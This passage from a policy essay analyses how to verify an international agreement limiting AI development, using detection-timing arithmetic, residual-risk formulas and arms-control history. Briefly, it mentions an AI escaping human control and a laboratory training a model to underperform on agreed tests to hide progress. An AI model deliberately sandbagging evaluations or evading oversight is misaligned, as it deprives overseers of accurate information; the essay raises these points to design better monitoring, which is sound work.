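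Several moderately good methods used together would be more dangerous than any of them alone. Suppose an attack destroys 95 per cent of an arsenal of 1,550 warheads, a cyberattack prevents the launch of half the surviving warheads, and missile defences stop 90 per cent of those launched. About four warheads would get through. With an arsenal of 600, roughly the size of China's in 2025, one or two would get through on average.

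But as Fearon noted of any disarming attack, the attacker could not have rehearsed it. If the cyberattack failed and the defences stopped only half the warheads, the victim in the larger example could still hit the attacker with 39. A leader would have to trust an AI's calculation that only four warheads would get through, not 39, and even four could destroy four cities.

Most ways to disarm a nuclear power therefore require equipment that takes time to build and that other countries might see. A hidden model could design submarine sensors, but someone would still have to spread them across an ocean. Cyberattacks are the exception, but a government worried about them can begin isolating and duplicating its command systems before signing any agreement.

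Countries without nuclear weapons have no such protection unless a nuclear-armed ally would fight for them. Nuclear weapons also would not deter an AI that had escaped human control and had no cities to lose.

### When certain detection comes too late

Suppose a government begins a hidden training run that will take six months, and monitors are certain to discover it by the end of month three. The other parties then need two months to settle the facts and two more to respond effectively. On these illustrative timings, the response takes effect at the end of month seven, a month after the run has finished, even though detection was certain.

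The response is in time only if

time to detect + time to judge + time to respond ≤ length of the run.

With four months needed for judgement and response, monitors have to discover a six-month run by the end of month two.

| Change to the plan | Response takes effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | End of month 7 | One month late |
| Detection a month earlier | End of month 6 | Just in time |
| Judgement in one month instead of two | End of month 6 | Just in time |
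| Both changes | End of month 5 | One month to spare |
| Response prepared while the facts are being settled | End of month 5 | One month to spare |

Suppose monitors are still certain to discover the run within three months, but are equally likely to do so at any moment in that period. They would have a two-thirds chance of finding it by the end of month two. Cutting the time for judgement to one month would raise the chance of a timely response from 67 to 100 per cent without any improvement in detection.

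Settling the facts may take more than two months. The dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar lasted six years. The Hudson Institute credits Iklé with foreseeing that American officials would find it politically inconvenient to protest violations. He also thought the public would have to see the evidence as authoritative and impartial. Roberts notes that many American allies lost faith in Washington's evidence during the 1980s, when the Reagan administration failed to convince them that the Soviet Union and its partners were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Some governments may also find it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to help punish the violator.

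Responding too quickly is also risky. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) ran exercises at RAND, described in *Infinite Potential*, in which participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response. That response would have required bypassing the American government's usual procedures, which exist partly to catch mistakes. Negotiators could save time more safely by agreeing beforehand on what counts as evidence and who examines it. Daley wants a rapid challenge process and checks during model training. A state could also begin a reversible first response before the investigation had finished.

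Failing to respond before the run ended would not always be disastrous. If the owner needed another month before the model could do serious harm, the original response would arrive just in time.

But a cheating state with more chips could also finish the run sooner. At the speed assumed earlier for Daley's agreement, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes six months on 16,000 H100s and three months on 32,000. Judgement and response take four months in the example, so a run on 32,000 chips would finish before other countries could stop it, even if they detected it on the first day. They would have to discover the hidden chips before training began.

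## Setting a standard without knowing whether covert gains would be decisive

Negotiators would have to write a detection probability into an agreement before anyone knew how much a party could gain from a hidden project. They can still calculate how strict the standard would have to be for each size of gain they think plausible.

Let a be the chance that a party attempts a serious violation while the agreement is in force, and p the chance that an undetected attempt proves decisive. As before, d is the chance of detection in time. The residual risk, which is the risk that remains despite the monitoring, is

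a × (1 − d) × p.

Suppose a government puts the chance of an attempt at 20 per cent and will tolerate a 0.1 per cent risk of a decisive violation. Then (1 − d) × p can be no more than 0.001/0.2, or 0.005.

| Chance that a missed attempt proves decisive (p) | Chance of escape the government can accept | Detection probability needed (d) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| 50% | 1% | 99% |
| 5% | 10% | 90% |
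| 1% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5% or less | 100% | none |

Most of the dispute over verification standards is about p, the probability that covert gains would be decisive. Two officials could agree about how likely cheating is and how much risk is bearable, but if they disagree about p, one could want a 99 per cent chance of detecting cheating and the other only 50 per cent.

The other numbers matter just as much, though. If the government would tolerate a 1 per cent risk instead of 0.1 per cent, the chance of detection it needs at a p of 50 per cent falls from 99 to 90 per cent. An official who wants a strict treaty, or no treaty, can either raise the estimate of p or lower the tolerated risk, but raising p looks more like a technical judgement.

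Reasonable estimates of p vary widely, as the earlier evidence on hidden leads showed. A government that can't choose between them can take an average, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. Suppose it sees a 10 per cent chance that p is 50 per cent and a 90 per cent chance that p is 1 per cent. The average is 5.9 per cent, so it needs a detection probability of about 92 per cent. The higher estimate contributes 5 of those 5.9 points, even though the government thinks it is probably wrong. The government could accept 50 per cent detection only if it ruled out the higher estimate completely.

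Better monitoring can also deter attempts. If raising d from 90 to 96 per cent cut a from 20 to 5 per cent, the residual risk at a p of 50 per cent would fall from 1 to 0.1 per cent, and the government would not need 99 per cent detection. American officials counted on this effect when they considered a ban on all nuclear tests under President Carter. A working group of the Special Coordination Committee noted that Soviet leaders would not know exactly how small a test the United States could detect. It expected fear of the consequences to keep them from cheating unless they had an urgent national security reason.

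A government that thought a hidden AI project would be decisive would have such a reason. So *a* and *p* probably rise together, and a government that worries about a high *p* should not count on deterrence to keep *a* low.

### Why access can cost more than it is worth

The formula allows a government to demand 99 per cent detection every time, but the government would need more access to the other side and would have to grant access in return. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) models a bargain between a state that might arm and another that monitors it. There must be enough monitoring to deter cheating, but if it reveals too much, the monitoring state would do better to use what it has learned to attack or build up its own arms. If no level of access meets both conditions, no agreement is possible.

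Coe and Vaynman find that two states could always reach a deal if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, even if one state could quickly acquire a decisive weapon and the other could respond only slowly. The inspected state would open up until detection was likely enough, and the monitoring would never have to be perfect. In their model, a high p therefore doesn't rule out an AI agreement unless the necessary inspections would also expose valuable secrets. But the result assumes that complying leaves the victim at least as able to respond as it would have been without a deal, which would be hard to guarantee under a halt.

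Iraq shows what can happen when verification requires more access than a government will allow. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but Saddam Hussein kept obstructing inspectors. His palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work, so inspectors needed to search them. But he also lived in them, and the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes was also responsible for his personal security. American officials generally took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003. A government that refused to let a rival into an AI data centre used by its intelligence services might look just as guilty.

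The INF Treaty shows how negotiators can lower the minimum standard of verification. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. It later proposed inspecting a single Soviet missile factory, using a sensor that could tell whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of other missiles. American officials knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but judged the monitoring good enough.

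Another way to lower the floor is to ban more. In the 1920s and 1930s the great powers could not agree on limits for air forces, partly because a factory making civilian aircraft could switch to bombers. Coe and Vaynman note that a ban on all mechanised vehicles would have been easier to check, because inspectors would not have needed to tell civilian vehicles from military ones. It would also have damaged the civilian economy far too much. MIRI's draft, with its very low limits on training and clusters, involves a similar trade-off. A world with few large data centres would be easier to inspect, but people would lose most of the benefits of advanced AI.

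The cycle of doubt and spying that Daley describes can push the minimum detection rate that governments need above the maximum they can safely allow. Suppose two governments need at least 85 per cent detection and can safely grant the access required for 90 per cent. Then a false rumour of cheating spreads, and legislators on one side insist on 92 per cent. Meanwhile, better AI tools allow each side to learn more from the same inspection data, so the other side will now grant only the access required for 80 per cent, and the two governments can no longer agree.

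Data that look harmless can still reveal sensitive information. Daley points out that a series of summary reports on chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that records of breakdowns could reveal how reliable a country's computers are. A rival could also store the data and analyse them years later with better systems, so a cautious government would judge each disclosure by what future tools might extract from it. Daley accepts that technology can sometimes reduce intrusion instead, and the INF sensor is a good reason to think so.

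He wants the two sides to test disputed methods of evasion before they settle their negotiating positions. They would agree on the assumptions, disclose who paid for the tests, have other scientists repeat them and publish the range of uncertainty. Opponents of a treaty would then find it harder to reopen an engineering dispute each time agreement came close. He expects this to slow the cycle but not break it. An international group of scientists did similar work for the nuclear test ban, but it took two decades.

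### Three inspections or seven

The test-ban talks started from a 1958 report in which scientists from both sides concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 per cent of underground tests as small as five kilotons. The scientists did not settle who would staff the posts or how to decide when a suspicious tremor needed an inspection. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that American officials usually proposed 20 inspections a year, aiming to check 20 per cent of the tremors in the Soviet Union that instruments could not identify. That implies about 100 such tremors a year.

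The table assumes that inspectors choose among 100 unidentified tremors at random and always recognise a test when they visit its site.

| Inspections a year | Chance of finding a single illegal test | Chance of finding at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 27% |
| 7 | 7% | 53% |
| 20 | 20% | 90% |

In practice, inspectors would have gone to the most suspicious sites first, so they would have done better than this. Seven inspections would have been a good deal better than three at exposing a series of tests, but neither number would have been much use against a single test. Whether that mattered depended on how much the Soviet Union could gain from one test, which seismographs could not measure.

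The Kennedy administration came to regard eight to ten inspections as enough to deter cheating, and in February 1963 it lowered its request again, to seven, according to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*. Kennedy was prepared to consider six or even five if the two sides could agree on how to carry them out. This suggests that seven was partly a bargaining position.

Khrushchev seems to have thought he was accepting an American offer. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, he wrote to Kennedy in December 1962 to accept two to four inspections, the number Soviet officials believed the American negotiator Arthur Dean had proposed in private. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten, and no interpreter had been present.

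Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that foreign inspectors would have discovered the Soviet Union's relative weakness, so he had more to protect than his test sites. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, three inspections may have been close to the most he could accept, and five close to the fewest Kennedy could accept. False alarms would have made that gap harder to close, because a country that may be punished even when it complies has less reason to comply.

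On 15 July 1963, when the final talks opened in Moscow, Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections. Three weeks later the governments signed the narrower treaty, which covered only tests in the atmosphere, outer space and the sea. The United States would monitor it with its own equipment. In 1961 a panel under the physicist James Fisk had estimated that the American system had a 60 to 90 per cent chance of detecting and identifying a Soviet or Chinese explosion of at least five kilotons on the ground or in the lower atmosphere (*Letter from Fisk to McCloy, March 21*). The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

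The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but Burr and Montford conclude that it also helped the superpowers develop new weapons by making underground testing routine. An AI agreement could likewise limit only what governments can monitor from outside, such as the construction of very large data centres. Governments could sign it sooner, but developers would have a strong incentive to move their most sensitive work to smaller sites.

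### Whether more dangerous weapons got stricter verification

If governments had always set standards according to danger, the most dangerous weapons would have the most intrusive inspections. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, looked for this pattern in 31 arms control agreements. The study came out of a two-day research event in April 2026 and used data from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. It scored each agreement from 0 to 100 based on the number of verification methods, inspectors' access and independence, whether inspections happen automatically, protections for satellites and other national technical means, and how many stages of a weapon's life the checks reach.

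On average, agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points more than the others, but there were large exceptions.

| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.7 |
| New START | 56.8 |
| INF Treaty | 53.7 |
| 2015 Iran nuclear deal | 48.8 |
| Open Skies Treaty | 36.5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.8 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.4 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.8 |

The two highest scores went to treaties that capped arsenals of thousands of warheads, where a small violation would have mattered least. The Biological Weapons Convention, a total ban, scored about a third as much as START I. Governments following Wiesner's reasoning would have done nearly the opposite. Wan and colleagues think politics explains the exceptions better than danger does. The United States and the Soviet Union each had the motive and the power to demand thorough inspections of the other, whereas treaties with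 many members tended to have weaker verification even when the weapons were as dangerous.

Jane Vaynman has since developed her own political explanation. She argues in her book, summarised in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control between rivals possible.

The scores measure what a treaty provides for, not how likely inspectors are to catch a cheat. Wan and colleagues also chose how much weight to give each component, though they published a tool that lets readers change the weights. The data include only agreements that governments concluded, so they omit the comprehensive test ban that failed in 1963 and every other agreement that governments abandoned because one side wanted more inspection than the other would allow. The study therefore can't show how often a demand for strict verification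 left the parties with no agreement.

For AI, Wan and colleagues expect reporting rules and agreed triggers for inspection to be easier to achieve than deep access to models and training data. Their findings also suggest that the United States and China, as rivals of similar standing, might accept stricter checks on each other than a worldwide treaty could impose.

### An imperfect deal against an open race

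Defense Secretary McNamara saw some risk in the American position on inspections, but told other officials that the United States would face a greater risk without a test ban. Kennedy (1963) made the same comparison publicly in *Towards a Strategy of Peace*, saying that no treaty could give absolute security against deception, but that a sufficiently effective one could carry far fewer risks than an uncontrolled arms race.

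The residual-risk formula omits this comparison. Suppose p is 50 per cent, the chance of an attempt is 20 per cent, and an AI agreement offers 90 per cent detection. The residual risk is then 1 per cent, ten times the limit in the first example, so a government that held to that limit would refuse to sign. But if the government and its rival are roughly equal, it might see a 10 per cent chance that the rival would gain a decisive advantage in an open race. In that case, signing would reduce the risk from 10 per cent to 1 per cent.

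Now suppose the government has a large lead in chips and models, and sees only a 0.5 per cent chance that its rival would win an open race. The agreement would stop development on both sides, so a hidden rival project could overtake the government's laboratories. The residual risk under the agreement is still 1 per cent, so signing would double the danger from the rival.

If r is the risk from the rival without an agreement, signing reduces that risk only when a(1 − d)p is less than r. In these examples a × p is 10 per cent. The equal competitor gains from an agreement with any chance of detection, while the leader needs a chance above 95 per cent. Two governments that agree on p could therefore want very different standards for the same treaty. The leader also has the most valuable secrets, so it would be especially reluctant to grant the same access that it needs from its rival.

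An agreement that allowed development to continue, like Daley's, would suit the leader better. If the leader kept advancing and p fell to 5 per cent as a result, its residual risk would be 0.1 per cent, well below the 0.5 per cent it faces in a race.

The halt might also look better to a leader that feared the AI itself. Suppose it puts the risk of losing control of AI at 3 per cent in a hurried race and 1 per cent under the halt, mostly from hidden projects. Adding the danger from the rival brings the total to 3.5 per cent for the race and 2 per cent for the halt. The leader would then have good reason to sign, even though the agreement made it more vulnerable to its rival.

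Rejecting a weak draft doesn't always lead to an open race, because the parties may go on to negotiate a better draft. That may take a long time, though. Governments failed to agree on a comprehensive test ban in 1963 and did not have a text to sign until 1996.

### Rules for choosing

A government that doesn't know p still needs a way to choose. Suppose it can have a strict agreement with 99 per cent detection, an ordinary one with 90 per cent, or none. A rival's decisive advantage would do it 1,000 units of harm. Exposing its secrets to inspectors would do 6 units of harm under the strict agreement and 1 under the ordinary one. As before, the chance of an attempt is 20 per cent.

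If p is 50 per cent, the average harm under the ordinary agreement is (0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 1,000) + 1 = 11, where the added 1 is for the lost secrets. The table gives the other results, using illustrative figures for the race.

| Choice | Average harm if p is 50% | Average harm if p is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Strict agreement | 7 | 6 |
| Ordinary agreement | 11 | 1.2 |
| Open race | 50 | 5 |

**Expected loss.** The government weights each column by how likely it thinks that value of p is, then chooses the agreement with the lowest total. It chooses the ordinary agreement unless it thinks there is more than about a 55 per cent chance that p is 50 per cent. This rule uses all the available information, but it requires a probability that nobody has good evidence for. The result also depends heavily on the loss assigned to a decisive defeat. If that loss were 10,000 units instead of 1,000, the government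 would choose the strict agreement once it thought there was more than about a 4 per cent chance that p is 50 per cent.

**Guarding against the worst case.** The government compares the worst result in each row and chooses the least bad, which here is the strict agreement. It doesn't need to estimate how likely each column is. But an official can always imagine something worse. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963) lists secret tests that the Soviet Union might carry out in the atmosphere over remote areas, under water and in space. The Joint Chiefs considered what the Soviet Union could learn by exploiting every such opportunity and judged the limited test ban militarily disadvantageous, though they admitted that the size of the disadvantage was hard to assess. (They later accepted the treaty on conditions, including better monitoring.) A Soviet general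 could have used the same rule to reject all inspections by assuming that the inspectors would be choosing targets for an attack.

**Least regret.** Regret is the difference between the result of a choice and the best result the government could have had for that value of p. The strict agreement's largest regret is 4.8 units, from accepting unnecessary inspections when p was low. The ordinary agreement's is 4, from monitoring too loosely when p was high, and the race's is 43. A government using this rule would choose the ordinary agreement, by a narrow margin, because its largest regret is the smallest.

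Unfortunately, the rule's answer can depend on options that nobody wants. Suppose someone proposes a worldwide halt with searches of every large building, which would do 4 units of harm if p is high and 30 if it is low. No sensible government would choose it on these figures. But adding it to the table reduces the lowest harm in the first column from 7 to 4, so the ordinary agreement's regret there rises from 4 to 7, and the rule now picks the strict agreement.

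All three calculations apply only if the rival will sign whichever agreement the government proposes. The rival might instead have a 20 per cent chance of accepting the strict agreement and a 70 per cent chance of accepting the ordinary one, with refusal leading to a race. If p is 50 per cent, proposing the strict agreement then gives an average harm of 0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 50, or about 41 units, compared with about 23 for the ordinary one. The ordinary proposal is now better even when the danger is high. The strict one would be worth proposing only if its chance of acceptance were above 63 per cent.

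### A standard that tightens

Governments could also start with a modest standard and agree on signs of danger that would bring in a stricter one. The stricter standard might apply once AI carried out a certain share of a laboratory's research without supervision, or once the measured pace of progress doubled.

Harack and colleagues offer some support for this. They observe that no agreement has been perfectly verifiable, and treat the certainty required as a political choice that depends on cost, time and security. They think governments could adjust that certainty fairly finely for AI, because many of the verification tools can be "ratcheted up or down". Inspectors could begin with the most advanced chips and add older ones later, and could shorten the delay before they see a data centre's records. The inspected country would probably want a long delay at first, since old records are less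 useful to spies. Checks that depend on watching people would be harder to expand than checks on hardware.

Greater certainty about the monitored chips may still leave many others unmonitored. Harack and colleagues imagine a flawless system that covers 80 per cent of a country's computing hardware, and say that whether the other 20 per cent matters depends on the purpose of the agreement. A cheat would probably use the unmonitored part. If a country had a million H100-equivalents, that part would be 200,000, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in about 15 days at the speed assumed earlier. A stricter standard would then have to cover more chips, because better checks on the first 80 per cent would make no difference.

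Timing is a harder problem. For the residual risk to stay constant, the chance of escaping detection has to halve every time p doubles. With the figures from the start of this section, a p of 2 per cent requires 75 per cent detection and a p of 8 per cent requires about 94 per cent. Suppose p doubles every four months and new monitoring takes eight months to install. If the governments start installing it when p reaches 2 per cent, p will be 8 per cent by the time it works. Just before then, with detection still at 75 per cent, the residual risk will be 0.4 per cent, four times the limit. To stay within the limit, they would have to prepare for the p they expected eight months ahead, which requires the forecasting they had hoped to avoid.

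Eight months may be optimistic. Harack and colleagues expect a new monitoring feature built into chips to take at least a few years, because manufacturers would have to make the new chips and owners would have to replace their old ones. The rules could also become outdated quickly. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari note in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that the inspection procedures of the 1997 Chemical Weapons Convention still largely work, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

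The signs could also come too late or be hidden. A self-improvement loop might pass its critical point before anyone saw progress accelerate, as Burtsev's model showed. A laboratory could hide its best results or train a model to do badly on the agreed tests. The government whose laboratory was closest to the threshold would know first and have the most to gain by disputing the evidence or leaving the agreement.

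Automatic triggers would help with some of this. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want unusual patterns of computing to set off inspections without an accusation from any government, because governments have often been unwilling to accuse a country with a powerful protector. The parties could also make the agreed sign trigger the stricter standard automatically, and install the equipment for it at the start, sealed and switched off. Once the sign appeared, a government that refused to switch the equipment on would be openly breaking the agreement, and the others would not have to spend months negotiating new access.
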